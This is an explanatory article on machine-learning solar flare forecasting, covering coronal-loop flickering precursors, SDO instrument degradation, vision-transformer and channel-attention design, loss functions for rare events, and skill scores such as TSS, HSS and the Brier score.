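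The 0.92 is suspiciously high. To reach it, a model would have to catch something like 96 per cent of flares and raise false alarms in only 4 per cent of quiet cases. *Toward Reliable Solar Flare Forecasting* got 0.83 from the same channel on a task that should be easier, because it had no C-class regions. Sun and colleagues kept only images within 30 degrees of the central meridian, which gives a clear view of each region but leaves out two-thirds of the visible longitudes and many of the strong flares. They also used three types of network. If they tried each one on each wavelength, they had 18 scores, and the highest of 18 scores from a small sample is probably due in part to luck. The figure could still be right, but it is poor evidence for dropping the other channels.

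### Flickering loops before flares

Brightness changes in coronal loops are a natural place to look for advance signs of a flare, if the atmosphere gives any. Kniezewski and colleagues studied 53 flares near the edge of the Sun, where the loops stand out against dark space. Of these, 24 were C-class (C5.0 or above), 25 were M-class and 4 were X-class. They drew a box around the loops above each flaring region, added up the light inside it every three minutes for six hours before the flare, and measured how much the total varied. For comparison, they did the same for 30 quiet periods in regions of similar magnetic complexity.

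The loops varied more before flares in all four channels examined, most clearly at 131 and 304 Å. At 131 Å, the variation before M-class flares was 2.3 times that of the quiet periods over the full six hours, and 4.25 times over the last two. At 171 Å the ratio stayed near 1.5 throughout. The ratios never fell to 1, so regions that produce flares may always be somewhat more variable, but the rise over the last four hours suggests that something also changes as a flare approaches.

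It is less clear how much of this is a true precursor. The quiet periods had no flares of C class or above for at least 12 hours, but before the 53 flares, Kniezewski and colleagues excluded only earlier flares of C5.0 or above, so weaker C-class flares could still add to the variation. They found that some of the sharp peaks at 131 Å coincided with weaker flares. A fairer comparison would allow the same small flares in both groups. Flickering can also have ordinary causes. Tajfirouze, Reale and colleagues (2016), in *EUV flickering of solar coronal loops*, attribute similar fluctuations at 94 and 335 Å to many small, random pulses of heat.

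The loops varied more before 60 to 80 per cent of C-class and M-class flares than they did in the quiet cases. Kniezewski and colleagues call this figure the method's accuracy, as did news reports, but it doesn't count false alarms, so a rule that predicted a flare from every region would score 100 per cent.

The warning time is uncertain too. Live Science's *Invisible 'flickering' on the sun could predict potentially dangerous solar flares* gives two to six hours, but in Scientific American's *Earth May Soon Get Early Solar Flare Warnings*, Emily Mason, one of the researchers, said it was one to two hours. The near-real-time images arrive about an hour late, which would use up half or all of the warning time Mason gave.

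The method also works only near the Sun's edge for now. Kniezewski and colleagues had no magnetic data for those regions, so they couldn't test whether flickering adds information that a magnetogram lacks. Mason hopes for a better view from Vigil, a European spacecraft due for launch in 2031 that should observe the Sun from the side.

The Jordan and London network could not have learned this signal from SDOBenchmark. The extra flickering is strongest over periods of several minutes, but each sample only has images from 12 hours, 5 hours, 90 minutes and 10 minutes before the forecast window. These can show that a region has grown or brightened over several hours, but they are too far apart to show whether its loops are flickering.

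### How an ageing instrument can mislead a model

SDO's ultraviolet channels have faded by different amounts. In *Multi-Channel Auto-Calibration for the Atmospheric Imaging Assembly using Machine Learning*, dos Santos, Bose and colleagues (2020) compared uncorrected images from May 2010 and August 2019 and found especially strong dimming at 304 and 335 Å. The cause may be organic material that escapes from the telescope's structure and settles on the optics, or detector damage from years of ultraviolet light.

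The instrument's images faded over the years, and the Sun was becoming quieter over much of the same period. In data from 2012 to 2017, most of the strong flares come from the early years, when the images were brighter. A network can easily learn that dark images mean few flares, which improves its training score even where the darkness comes from the instrument. Putting all images of a region in either the training set or the test set doesn't expose this error, because the test regions come from the same years and have the same fading. The network would tend to miss flares when the Sun is active again but the images are darker than ever, as in 2026.

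Using several channels can make this worse. The channels fade at different rates, so the ratio between them drifts. If 304 Å loses half its sensitivity while 171 Å stays the same, the light from cool gas appears to have halved. Francisco and colleagues suspect that the combination of 94, 193 and 211 Å is useful because of the channels' relative brightness, which unequal fading distorts.

Subtracting one image in a sequence from another, as the Jordan and London network does, only partly corrects for the instrument's loss of sensitivity. The instrument barely ages in 12 hours, so the subtraction won't create a false change. But if a channel has lost half its sensitivity, a real brightening looks half as large. Dividing one image by the other would cancel the loss, at least where the signal is strong.

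Researchers can correct the images, but not perfectly. They usually compare the images with measurements from another SDO instrument, and they check that instrument by launching a near-copy on a rocket about every two years. Part of the instrument stopped working in May 2014, and a model of the Sun's output has replaced its data since then. According to dos Santos and colleagues, this comparison introduced errors of about 4 per cent before the failure and as much as 25 per cent afterwards.

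They trained a network to estimate the fading from the images themselves, using corrected images that they had artificially dimmed. On this task, extra wavelengths clearly helped. The network's estimate was within 0.05 of the true dimming factor in 78 per cent of cases with one channel and 85 per cent with seven. A simple method based on the brightness of the quiet Sun was that accurate in 51 per cent of cases.

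The camera's automatic exposure control, like its ageing, can mislead a model. Galvez and colleagues explain that during a flare, the camera cuts its exposure time from a few seconds to tens of milliseconds. Unless researchers correct for this, the whole image looks darker just when part of the Sun is at its brightest. A network could learn to treat dark images as a sign of high activity, and it might forecast well until someone corrected the images.

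The best check is a test on later years. When Francisco and colleagues tested their networks this way, the HSS of the 1600 Å network fell by 24 per cent and its TSS by 26 per cent, while scores for the other channels stayed about the same. They suggest that the 1600 Å network had learned irrelevant features or patterns specific to the earlier solar cycle. They had corrected their images for the instrument's ageing, but an imperfect correction could also have caused the drop.

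## How a transformer turns the images into a forecast

24 Канал names four techniques in Alatum and Nikolau's network but gives few details. All four have standard forms, which other flare models also use.

| Technique | Reported for this network | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Light layers that pick out local patterns | Their number, and whether they come before the transformer or run beside it |
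| Vision Transformer | Encodes relations across the whole image | Patch size, number of layers, any earlier training on other images |
| Attention between channels | Replaces a plain average of the ten channels | How the network calculates the weights |
| Temporal differencing | Emphasises short-term change in magnetic structures | Whether the network also receives the original images |

### Convolution for local patterns

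A convolutional layer slides a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. For example, a 3 by 3 filter might have −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 in the right. Over part of a magnetogram where the field is 800 gauss everywhere (the gauss is the usual unit for the Sun's magnetic field), the products add up to 0. Where the field drops from 800 gauss in the left column to −600 in the right, the result is 3 × (−600) − 3 × 800 = −4,200. This filter therefore responds to vertical boundaries between opposite polarities, where active regions tend to store energy.

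In a real network, each layer has many filters, and training sets the numbers in them. A 3 by 3 filter has only nine numbers to learn for each input channel. The layer applies the same numbers across the whole image, so a filter that learns to detect a pattern in one corner can detect it anywhere else. Convolution can therefore learn from relatively little training data.

The weakness of a convolutional network is that each 3 by 3 layer carries information only one pixel further in each direction. A plain stack of these layers would need 128 of them before a single output could depend on both the left and right edges of an image 256 pixels wide. Most networks need fewer layers because they shrink the image between layers, but this loses fine detail.

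### Patches and attention across the image

The Vision Transformer comes from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, who showed that a network can classify photographs very well without any convolution. It cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches with sides of P pixels, which gives

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. SDOBenchmark images are 256 by 256 pixels, so patches of 16 by 16 would give 65,536 / 256 = 256 patches. The network multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest version. It then adds a second learned vector that depends on the patch's position. Without this position vector, shuffling the patches would not change the forecast at all.

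Attention then updates each patch's vector with information from the other patches. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the standard formula:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Three learned matrices turn each patch's vector into a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are tables of these queries, keys and values, with one row for each patch. The T means that K's rows and columns swap places, so that QK^T contains the dot product of every query with every key: the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The symbol d_k stands for the length of a query or key. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For a single patch i, the formula comes to

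$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

where q_i is the query of patch i, k_j and v_j are the key and value of patch j, α_ij is the weight of patch j in the new vector for patch i, and j and m run over all patches. A patch on one sunspot can therefore take in information from a spot on the far side of the region in a single step.

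Dividing by √d_k keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. If the numbers in the queries and keys are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their dot products have a typical size of √d_k, which is 8 when d_k is 64. Without the division, a patch whose score is 8 points higher than another's gets about 3,000 times the weight. Dividing by 8 reduces the gap to 1 point and the ratio to about 2.7. Vaswani and colleagues suspect that very large scores slow down training, because small adjustments then hardly change the weights.

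One set of weights gives each patch only one weighted average, so transformers run several sets in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. The smallest Vision Transformer has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. An extra vector that belongs to no patch collects information from all the patches, and its final state summarises the image.

This flexibility requires a lot of training data. A Vision Transformer starts with almost no built-in information about which patches are neighbours and has to learn it from examples. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained it on 1.3 million photographs without strong measures against memorisation, it did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size. It matched or outperformed them only after training on 14 million to 300 million images. SDOBenchmark has at most 333,440 training images.

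One remedy is to start from a network already trained on other images. Riggi and colleagues took a transformer trained on about 10 billion images from the web, kept ten of its layers fixed and adapted the rest to magnetograms. Another remedy, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues also describe, is a hybrid in which convolutional layers process the image first and the transformer receives patches of their output. The convolutional layers then supply the local structure that the transformer would otherwise have to learn. The Jordan and London network may work like this, but the description in 24 Канал also fits a network whose convolutional layers run beside the transformer.

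### The cost of relating every patch to every other

An image divided into 256 patches needs 256 × 256 = 65,536 attention weights per head. Ten channels, each imaged at four different times, make 40 images and 10,240 patches. If every patch attends to every other, each head needs 104,857,600 weights, which is 1,600 times as many for 40 times the data. At two bytes each, the weights for 12 heads in each of 12 layers would fill about 30 gigabytes for one sample. Software can avoid storing them all at once but still has to calculate them.

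In *Deep Space Weather Model*, Nagashima and Sugiura (2025) cite this growth as a reason not to use attention in the forecasting part of their model, which processes long series of ten-channel images of the whole Sun. They instead use state space models, which carry a running summary from one step to the next. A network that processes short sequences of images of single active regions can still use attention if it divides up the computation.

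| Arrangement | Patches or images related at once | Weights per head |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 images together | 10,240 patches | 104,857,600 |
| Ten channels stacked in each patch, four times together | 1,024 patches | 1,048,576 |
| Each image alone, then the 40 image summaries | 256 patches, then 40 images | 2,623,040 |

Stacking requires the least computation. Each patch then holds 2,560 values instead of 256, just as a patch of a colour photograph holds red, green and blue values. But it mixes the channels in the first step, before the network has extracted any patterns from them.

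Encoding each image first and combining the results later takes about a fortieth as much computation as relating everything at once. It also lets the network process each kind of image separately before mixing them. Two recent solar models encode and then combine images taken at different times, but they use a transformer at different stages. *Predicting Associations between Solar Flares and Coronal Mass Ejections* (Li, Yurchyshyn and colleagues, 2026) uses a Vision Transformer with 16 by 16 patches to encode each of ten hourly magnetograms, then an older type of sequence network to combine them and forecast whether a flare will come with an ejection. *Solar Flare Prediction Using a Hybrid Convolutional Neural Network and Transformer Model* (Cao and Zhao, 2026) uses a convolutional network to reduce each magnetogram to 2,048 numbers, then a transformer to relate six of these summaries, so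 attention covers only 36 pairs. Cao and Zhao found that longer sequences gave better forecasts but made the model take much longer to train.

Once each image has been encoded as a single vector, the network can no longer compare matching places in different images. Hot loops directly above a polarity boundary may well be a stronger sign of a coming flare than equally hot loops at the edge of the region. The network can use that difference only if the vectors for the magnetogram and the 94 Å image happen to preserve the positions.

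24 Канал describes attention between channels as a separate step, which suggests that Alatum and Nikolau's network encodes the images first, but the outlet does not confirm this.

### Combining the channels

To combine channels with attention, a network can calculate a score for each one from the features of its image and turn the scores into softmax weights:

$$\alpha_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

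where s_c is the score of channel c, α_c is its weight, and k runs over all channels. Suppose there are three channels, and the network has reduced each to one feature, where a higher value points towards a flare. (A real network would have hundreds of features for each channel.)

| Channel | Score s | e^s | Weight | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetogram | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.9 |
| 94 Å | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 0.6 |
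| 171 Å | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 0.1 |

Dividing each value in the third column by the column's total, 11.107, gives the weights in the second-last column. The weighted sum of the features is 0.665 × 0.9 + 0.245 × 0.6 + 0.090 × 0.1 = 0.75. A plain average, which weights each channel by one third, gives a lower result of 0.53 because the uninformative 171 Å image counts as much as the magnetogram.

The scores depend on the images, so the weights change from sample to sample. 24 Канал is referring to this when it reports that the model determines which wavelengths are most informative at a given moment. But a network could easily beat a plain average by learning one fixed weight per channel, which would give 171 Å a low weight if it were usually unhelpful. To show that attention itself is useful, the researchers would have to compare it with fixed learned weights.

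Softmax weights also sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others. If the 94 Å image brightens and its score rises from 1 to 3, the magnetogram's weight falls from 0.665 to 0.259, even though the magnetogram hasn't changed. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) treats this as a drawback for some tasks and also tries sigmoid weights, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), each of which depends only on its own score s. With sigmoid weights, the 94 Å weight would rise from 0.73 to 0.95 and the magnetogram's would stay at 0.88. They seem a sensible choice for solar images, since a strong signal in the corona is no reason to disregard the magnetic field.

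Nagashima and Sugiura use sigmoid weights for their ten channels. Removing the module that contains these weights lowered the TSS from 0.54 to 0.44. This is weak evidence for the weighting, because the module also contains convolutional layers and the lower score varied by about 0.17 between test periods. Removing a second module as well raised the score slightly, to 0.46. *A Deep Learning Framework for Predicting Solar EUV Irradiance During Significant Flares* (2026) describes a related weighting in a 13-channel network that forecasts the Sun's ultraviolet output rather than flares.

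A third approach is cross-attention, in which the queries come from one kind of data and the keys and values come from another. *The Deep Learning-Based Dual-Branch Multimodal Fusion Model for Solar Flare Prediction* (2026) uses cross-attention to combine the features a Vision Transformer extracts from a magnetogram with magnetic measurements of the same region.

Many SDOBenchmark samples are incomplete, so the model needs a way to handle missing channels. Nagashima and Sugiura fill a missing image with zeros if less than a quarter of a sample is missing, and *FLARE-SSM* (2025) describes the same rule. The meaning of a zero depends on how the researchers scaled the images. In the magnetograms that Riggi and colleagues used, a pixel value of 0 stands for −2,550 gauss or less, so an image full of zeros would represent a very strong field of one polarity. A cleaner option with softmax is to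 set the missing channel's score to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly 0. In the three-channel example, removing 94 Å this way would leave weights of 0.88 for the magnetogram and 0.12 for 171 Å.

### Differences between successive images

Temporal differencing subtracts an earlier image from a later one, pixel by pixel. Here is a tiny magnetogram of 3 by 3 pixels, in gauss, in which some negative field strengthens next to a positive sunspot:

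$$\begin{pmatrix} 800 & -600 & 0\\ 800 & -200 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 800 & -200 & 0\\ 800 & -200 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -400 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The difference isolates the one pixel that changed but discards the sunspot next to it. The result would be the same whether the neighbouring field were 3,000 gauss or zero, yet new negative field beside a strong positive spot is far more worrying than the same field on its own. A network given only differences would have no direct measure of how much energy a region had already stored, so it probably needs the original images too.

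Subtraction works only if the images line up. Suppose nothing on the Sun changes but the later image is one pixel too far to the right:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 800 & -200\\ 0 & 800 & -200\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 800 & -200 & 0\\ 800 & -200 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -800 & 1000 & -200\\ -800 & 1000 & -200\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The false change of 1,000 gauss is two and a half times the real change in the first example. It is also largest at the polarity boundary, where a real change would matter most.

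Even when the images are perfectly aligned, the Sun's rotation can make a steady magnetic field appear to change. An ordinary magnetogram records only the part of the field that points towards Earth. The first two images in an SDOBenchmark sample are seven hours apart, during which the Sun rotates by about 4 degrees. A steady, upright field of 1,000 gauss would appear to weaken from 643 to 588 gauss as it moved from 50 to 54 degrees from the centre of the disk. A network could learn to allow for this if it had the region's position, or if its training data included enough regions in each part of the disk.

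The intervals are also uneven, at seven hours, three and a half hours, and then 80 minutes. A change of 400 gauss is a rate of about 57 gauss an hour over the first interval and 300 over the last. Dividing each difference by the elapsed time would make them comparable, but the article does not mention whether Alatum and Nikolau do this.

If the middle image of three is missing and software replaces it with zeros, which stand for no field, the first difference shows the whole sunspot vanishing and the second shows it coming back. Cao and Zhao replace a missing image with the average of its neighbours, and Li and colleagues interpolate in a similar way across longer gaps. This avoids these false jumps but spreads any real change evenly over the gap, so a sudden change of 400 gauss becomes two changes of 200. When a missing image has only one neighbour, Cao and Zhao copy that neighbour, so the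 difference is zero. The network then can't distinguish missing data from a quiet region unless it also receives a marker for missing images.

Preparing the images can shrink or erase the changes between them. Bauer, Asensio Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *ARENA*, clipped field values to ±300 gauss before training. That may suit their network, which does not use differences, but it would reduce the −400 in the first example to −100. The magnetograms that Riggi and colleagues used divide a range of 5,100 gauss into 256 steps, so changes of less than about 20 gauss can disappear. Francisco and colleagues found that JPEG compression did not significantly affect their forecasts. It might do more harm to differences, because subtracting one image from another cancels the large constant part but not the compression errors.

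### From a score to an alarm

After the network has combined its images, a final layer reduces everything to one number z, which can be positive or negative. The sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A z of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a z of −1.5 gives 0.18. The network raises an alarm if p is at least a threshold τ. Many studies, including that of Li and colleagues, use 0.5 by default. Riggi and colleagues also tried the threshold that gave the best average TSS on their validation data. They considered only thresholds at which the network caught at least half the flares and at least 15 per cent of its alarms were correct.

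The output often overstates the probability of a flare, because many researchers train on a mix with far more flares than the Sun produces. Suppose half the training samples precede a flare, but in reality only 4 per cent do. An output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the training mix. On the real Sun the odds are 9 × 4/96 = 0.375 to 1, a probability of 27 per cent. An output of 0.5 corresponds to just 4 per cent, so an alarm threshold of 0.5 would trigger an alarm whenever the real probability reached 4 per cent.

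### Training for rare events

Training reduces a measure of error called the loss function. Because flares are rare, an ordinary loss can become quite low while the network predicts quiet conditions almost every time, as Bauer and colleagues saw with their model. They got the best results by discarding quiet observations until the training set was balanced. Giving flares more weight in the loss also helped, but less consistently.

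Weighted cross-entropy is the simplest loss of this kind:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[w\,y_i\ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

N is the number of samples, y_i is 1 if a flare followed sample i and 0 if not, and p_i is the network's output. The weight w is usually the number of quiet samples divided by the number of flare samples. Riggi and colleagues had 275,854 quiet and 23,395 flare images after removing some of the quiet ones, which gives a w of about 12. An error on a flare then adds 12 times as much to the loss as an equal error on a quiet region. This weighting distorts the output probabilities much as a balanced training set does.

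The focal loss reduces the influence of cases that the network already gets right:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,(1-q_i)^{\gamma}\ln q_i$$

Here q_i is the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome, so it is p_i for a flare and 1 − p_i for a quiet case. The weight α_i balances the two classes (it is not an attention weight), and γ sets how strongly the loss shrinks for easy cases. With ordinary cross-entropy, a missed flare with an output of 0.2 adds about 31 times as much to the loss as a quiet region with an output of 0.05. With equal class weights and γ = 2, the value that both Li and colleagues and Riggi and colleagues chose, it adds about 8,000 times as much, so thousands of easy quiet regions no longer outweigh one missed flare.

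The focal loss could backfire for flares. The hardest quiet cases include regions that looked ready to erupt but did not. If chance determines whether such a region erupts today or tomorrow, the focal loss gives the most weight to cases that the network cannot learn.

A score-oriented loss uses the TSS itself. The ordinary TSS is no good for training because it changes only when an output crosses the threshold, and small adjustments to the network usually leave it exactly the same. The solution is to count probabilities instead of alarms:

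$$L = -\left[\frac{\sum_i y_i p_i}{\sum_i y_i} - \frac{\sum_i (1-y_i)p_i}{\sum_i (1-y_i)}\right]$$

Suppose the model outputs 0.8 and 0.4 for two flares, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 for four quiet regions. At a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary TSS is 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25. The smooth version is 1.2/2 − 1.2/4 = 0.30. If the output for the missed flare rises from 0.4 to 0.45, the ordinary score stays at 0.25, but the smooth score rises to 0.325, so the training program can use it to detect the improvement.

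The choice of loss may matter less in practice than in theory. Riggi and colleagues trained the same image model with all three kinds of loss, five times for each setup, and found no statistically significant differences. All their setups compensated for the rarity of flares in some way, so the result does not mean that researchers can ignore the imbalance. Nagashima and Sugiura added several losses together, including the squared error of the probabilities, which penalises overstated risks as well as missed flares. 24 Канал does not report which loss or threshold the Jordan and London network uses.

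### What attention weights can explain

Attention weights are not enough to explain a forecast. If the network gives 94 Å a weight of 0.7 just before a flare, that does not show that the hot gas seen at that wavelength caused the forecast or the flare.

A channel's weight controls how much its features contribute to the mix, but later layers determine how those features affect the forecast. A channel with a large weight could therefore lower the flare probability. Its weight may also have risen only because the other channels' scores fell. Patch weights are similarly hard to interpret. After a few layers of attention, each patch's vector contains information from the whole image, so a large weight on one patch doesn't mean that the pixels in that patch mattered.

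Even a channel that does drive the forecast may do so for the wrong reason. For example, a network could weight a channel heavily because the channel fades over time and so indicates the year.

Bauer and colleagues ran one of the few numerical checks of attention weights in flare forecasting. Their network takes all the active regions visible at one time, about seven on average, and combines them with softmax weights, as in the three-channel example. Its training labels record only whether a strong flare followed somewhere on the Sun. They compared the weights with a catalogue of which region produced each flare in 2017. When more than one region was visible, the region with the largest weight was the right one in 87.1 per cent of cases, and the right one was always among the top two.

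This is good evidence that attention can find where a flare will come from. The reported margin of error, 0.7 percentage points, covers only the differences between five trained versions of the network, not the uncertainty from the small number of flares. The observations are two hours apart, so a single flare can count as up to 12 cases. It would also help to know how often the flare came from the largest sunspot group, since always picking that group might do nearly as well.

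The attention weights were much less useful for predicting when a flare would come. In July 2017, one region received most of the attention for many days and produced two strong flares. The forecast probability stayed high before, between and after them, and dropped only when the region disappeared from the data. Across 2017, false alarms often came just before or just after correct ones. Bauer and colleagues conclude that their network learns how prone a region is to flare, while the 24-hour window puts a sharp cutoff on a tendency that changes gradually. This finding, though from a different network, gives some support to Alatum and Nikolau's view that their false alarms come from regions that were ready to erupt.

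Changing the input is a better test of an explanation. Researchers can replace the 94 Å image with one from a quiet region, keep everything else the same and measure how much the forecast changes. They can also retrain the network without that channel. If the forecasts hardly change, the channel was not essential, even if its weight was high. If they get much worse, the network depended on the channel, but the hot gas seen at 94 Å could still be a by-product of the process that triggers the flare. Telling a by-product from a cause takes physical evidence, such as a simulation in which researchers change only one process.

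## How the accuracy of a flare forecast is measured

A threshold turns a network's probabilities into alarms, and each forecast then has one of four outcomes. A flare that follows an alarm is a hit (true positive, TP), and a flare without an alarm is a miss (false negative, FN). An alarm with no flare is a false alarm (false positive, FP), and no alarm with no flare is a correct quiet forecast (true negative, TN).

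A hypothetical test has 1,000 cases, each covering one active region over one 24-hour window. In 30 of them, the region produces a flare of M1.0 or stronger.

| | Flare | No flare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 24 hits | 97 false alarms | 121 |
| No alarm | 6 misses | 873 correct quiet forecasts | 879 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

### Accuracy, precision and the two skill scores

Accuracy is the share of all forecasts that were right:

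$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FN+FP+TN} = \frac{24+873}{1000} = 89.7\%$$

A rule that never predicts a flare is right in all 970 quiet cases, so its accuracy is 97 per cent. This is higher than the forecast's accuracy, but the rule is useless because it misses every flare. Camporeale and Berger (2025), in *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*, applied the same rule to real days and found that never predicting an X-class flare anywhere on the Sun would have been right on 97.4 per cent of them.

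Precision is the share of alarms that were right:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{24}{121} = 20\%$$

Four out of five alarms are false. The hit rate, often called recall or probability of detection, is the share of flares that were forecast, here 24/30 or 80 per cent. Two other scores leave out the correct quiet forecasts. The F1 score, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), combines precision and hit rate and is 0.32 here. The critical success index, TP/(TP + FP + FN), is 0.19.

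The true skill statistic subtracts the false alarm rate from the hit rate:

$$\text{TSS} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} - \frac{FP}{FP+TN} = \frac{24}{30} - \frac{97}{970} = 0.80 - 0.10 = 0.70$$

A perfect forecast scores 1. Always warning and never warning both score 0, as does random guessing on average.

The Heidke skill score compares the number of correct forecasts with the number E that the same 121 alarms would get right if they fell on cases at random:

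$$E = \frac{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)+(FN+TN)(FP+TN)}{n} = \frac{121\times 30 + 879\times 970}{1000} = 856.3$$

$$\text{HSS} = \frac{TP+TN-E}{n-E} = \frac{897-856.3}{1000-856.3} = 0.28$$

where n is the number of cases. Some flare papers use the same name for a different score, which measures the improvement over never warning. *Solar Flare Prediction Using SDO/HMI Vector Magnetic Field Data* (2014) sets out both versions. On the second, the invented forecast gets (897 − 970)/30, or −2.4, so it matters which one a paper means. HSS here always means the first.

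The same forecast therefore gets a good TSS but a mediocre HSS. The TSS treats flares and quiet cases as separate groups, so one more hit would add 1/30, while one fewer false alarm would add only 1/970. A missed flare therefore lowers the TSS about as much as 32 false alarms. *Solar Flare Prediction Using SDO/HMI Vector Magnetic Field Data* gives the example of a satellite operator who can answer an alarm by turning the spacecraft's shielded side towards the incoming particles. This weighting may suit that operator, since a miss could break the satellite. A user for whom each alarm is expensive would want a miss to count as fewer false alarms.

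Two forecasts with the same TSS can also perform very differently in practice. In *How to Train Your Flare Prediction Model*, Ahmadzadeh, Aydın and colleagues (2021) compare two hypothetical models on 5,100 cases, 100 of them with flares. The first correctly predicts 80 flares with no false alarms, and the second correctly predicts 90 with 500 false alarms. Both have a TSS of 0.8, but the HSS is 0.89 for the first and about 0.23 for the second. Camporeale and Berger complain that many flare papers report a TSS above 0.8 without mentioning that nearly all the alarms were false.

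### How the base rate changes the scores

The base rate is the share of cases in which a flare occurs, 3 per cent in the invented test. If a researcher tests the same forecast on 500 flares and 500 quiet cases, with the same hit rate and false alarm rate, it has 400 hits, 100 misses, 50 false alarms and 450 correct quiet forecasts. Precision rises to 89 per cent and the HSS to 0.70, although the forecast is no better than before.

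| Base rate | Accuracy | Precision | HSS | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.9% | 7% | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 3% | 89.7% | 20% | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| 6% | 89.4% | 34% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 85.0% | 89% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

*Verification of operational solar flare forecast* (2017) gives the general formula for the share of alarms that are false:

$$\text{share of false alarms} = \frac{(1-s)F}{sH+(1-s)F}$$

where s is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate. At a base rate of 3 per cent and a hit rate of 80 per cent, half the alarms are right only if the false alarm rate is below about 2.5 per cent. For X-class flares, which follow perhaps 0.4 per cent of cases, the invented forecast's rates would make 97 per cent of its alarms false.

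Many published studies use balanced tests. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Solar Flare Prediction*, forecast flares of at least C class and report a precision of 86 per cent. Their data originally had about 20 quiet samples for each flare sample, and they discarded quiet samples until the numbers were about equal. At the original ratio, their hit rate of 89 per cent and a false alarm rate of about 14 per cent would give a precision of roughly 24 per cent, if the quiet samples they kept are typical of the rest.

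In *Predicting Solar Flares Using CNN and LSTM on Two Solar Cycles*, Sun, Bobra and colleagues (2022) deliberately balanced their test sets so that the base rate was the same in testing as in training. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues object that this distorts reality, and they resample only the training data. The choice hardly affects the TSS if researchers discard quiet cases at random, because the false alarm rate then stays about the same. Precision and the HSS, however, indicate how well a model would perform in daily use only if the test set has a realistic base rate.

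Published scores can sometimes give a clue to the mix of flaring and non-flaring cases in the test set. Riggi and colleagues list one transformer with a TSS of 0.70 and an HSS of 0.25, much like the invented forecast, and an older sequence network with 0.68 on both. Equal scores can result from a balanced test set, but they also occur when a model issues exactly as many alarms as there are flares, so the four counts are needed to tell which explanation applies.

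### Probability forecasts and the Brier score

A probability forecast is calibrated, or reliable, if its stated probabilities match how often flares occur. For example, flares should follow about 30 per cent of its 30 per cent forecasts. Forecasters check this with a reliability diagram, which plots the observed frequency of flares against the stated probability. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Camporeale and Berger drew such diagrams for NOAA's daily full-disk forecasts. For M-class flares forecast one day ahead, the points lay close to the diagonal. In the forecasts made three days ahead, flares followed the 80 per cent forecasts only about 60 per cent of the time.

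The Brier score measures the average squared error of the probabilities:

$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

where p_i is the stated probability for case i, and y_i is 1 if a flare followed and 0 if not. Lower is better. Like accuracy, it flatters forecasts of rare events: always stating a zero chance of an X-class flare would have scored an excellent-looking 0.026 on Camporeale and Berger's data. The Brier skill score, 1 − BS/BS_ref, therefore compares the forecast with one that states the base rate every time.

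If the invented forecast gives a probability of 20 per cent for each of its 121 alarms and 0.7 per cent for everything else, which is close to the observed frequencies, its Brier score is 0.025. A forecast of 3 per cent every time scores 0.029, so the invented forecast has a Brier skill score of about 0.13. If it instead gives 90 per cent for the same alarms and 10 per cent for the rest, an alarm threshold of 50 per cent produces the same hits and false alarms as before, and the same TSS of 0.70. But its Brier score rises to 0.092 and its skill score falls to −2.2, because the probabilities are now far higher than the observed frequencies.

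Good calibration doesn't prove skill, because a forecaster who states the base rate every day is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a dangerous region from a harmless one. *Forecasting Solar Flares with the EVEREST Transformer* reports both a strong TSS and a low expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. The low calibration error would mean little without the strong TSS, since most regions are quiet and a model can get a small average gap by stating low probabilities nearly everywhere.

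Good forecasts of rare events tend to give low probabilities. If the available data rarely justify a probability above 30 per cent, a calibrated forecast will rarely go higher. Several of the operational systems in *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods. II* hardly ever issue high probabilities, especially for larger flares.

### How the threshold changes the TSS

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every alarm threshold. The area under it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect forecast. The TSS at any threshold is the height of the curve above the diagonal.

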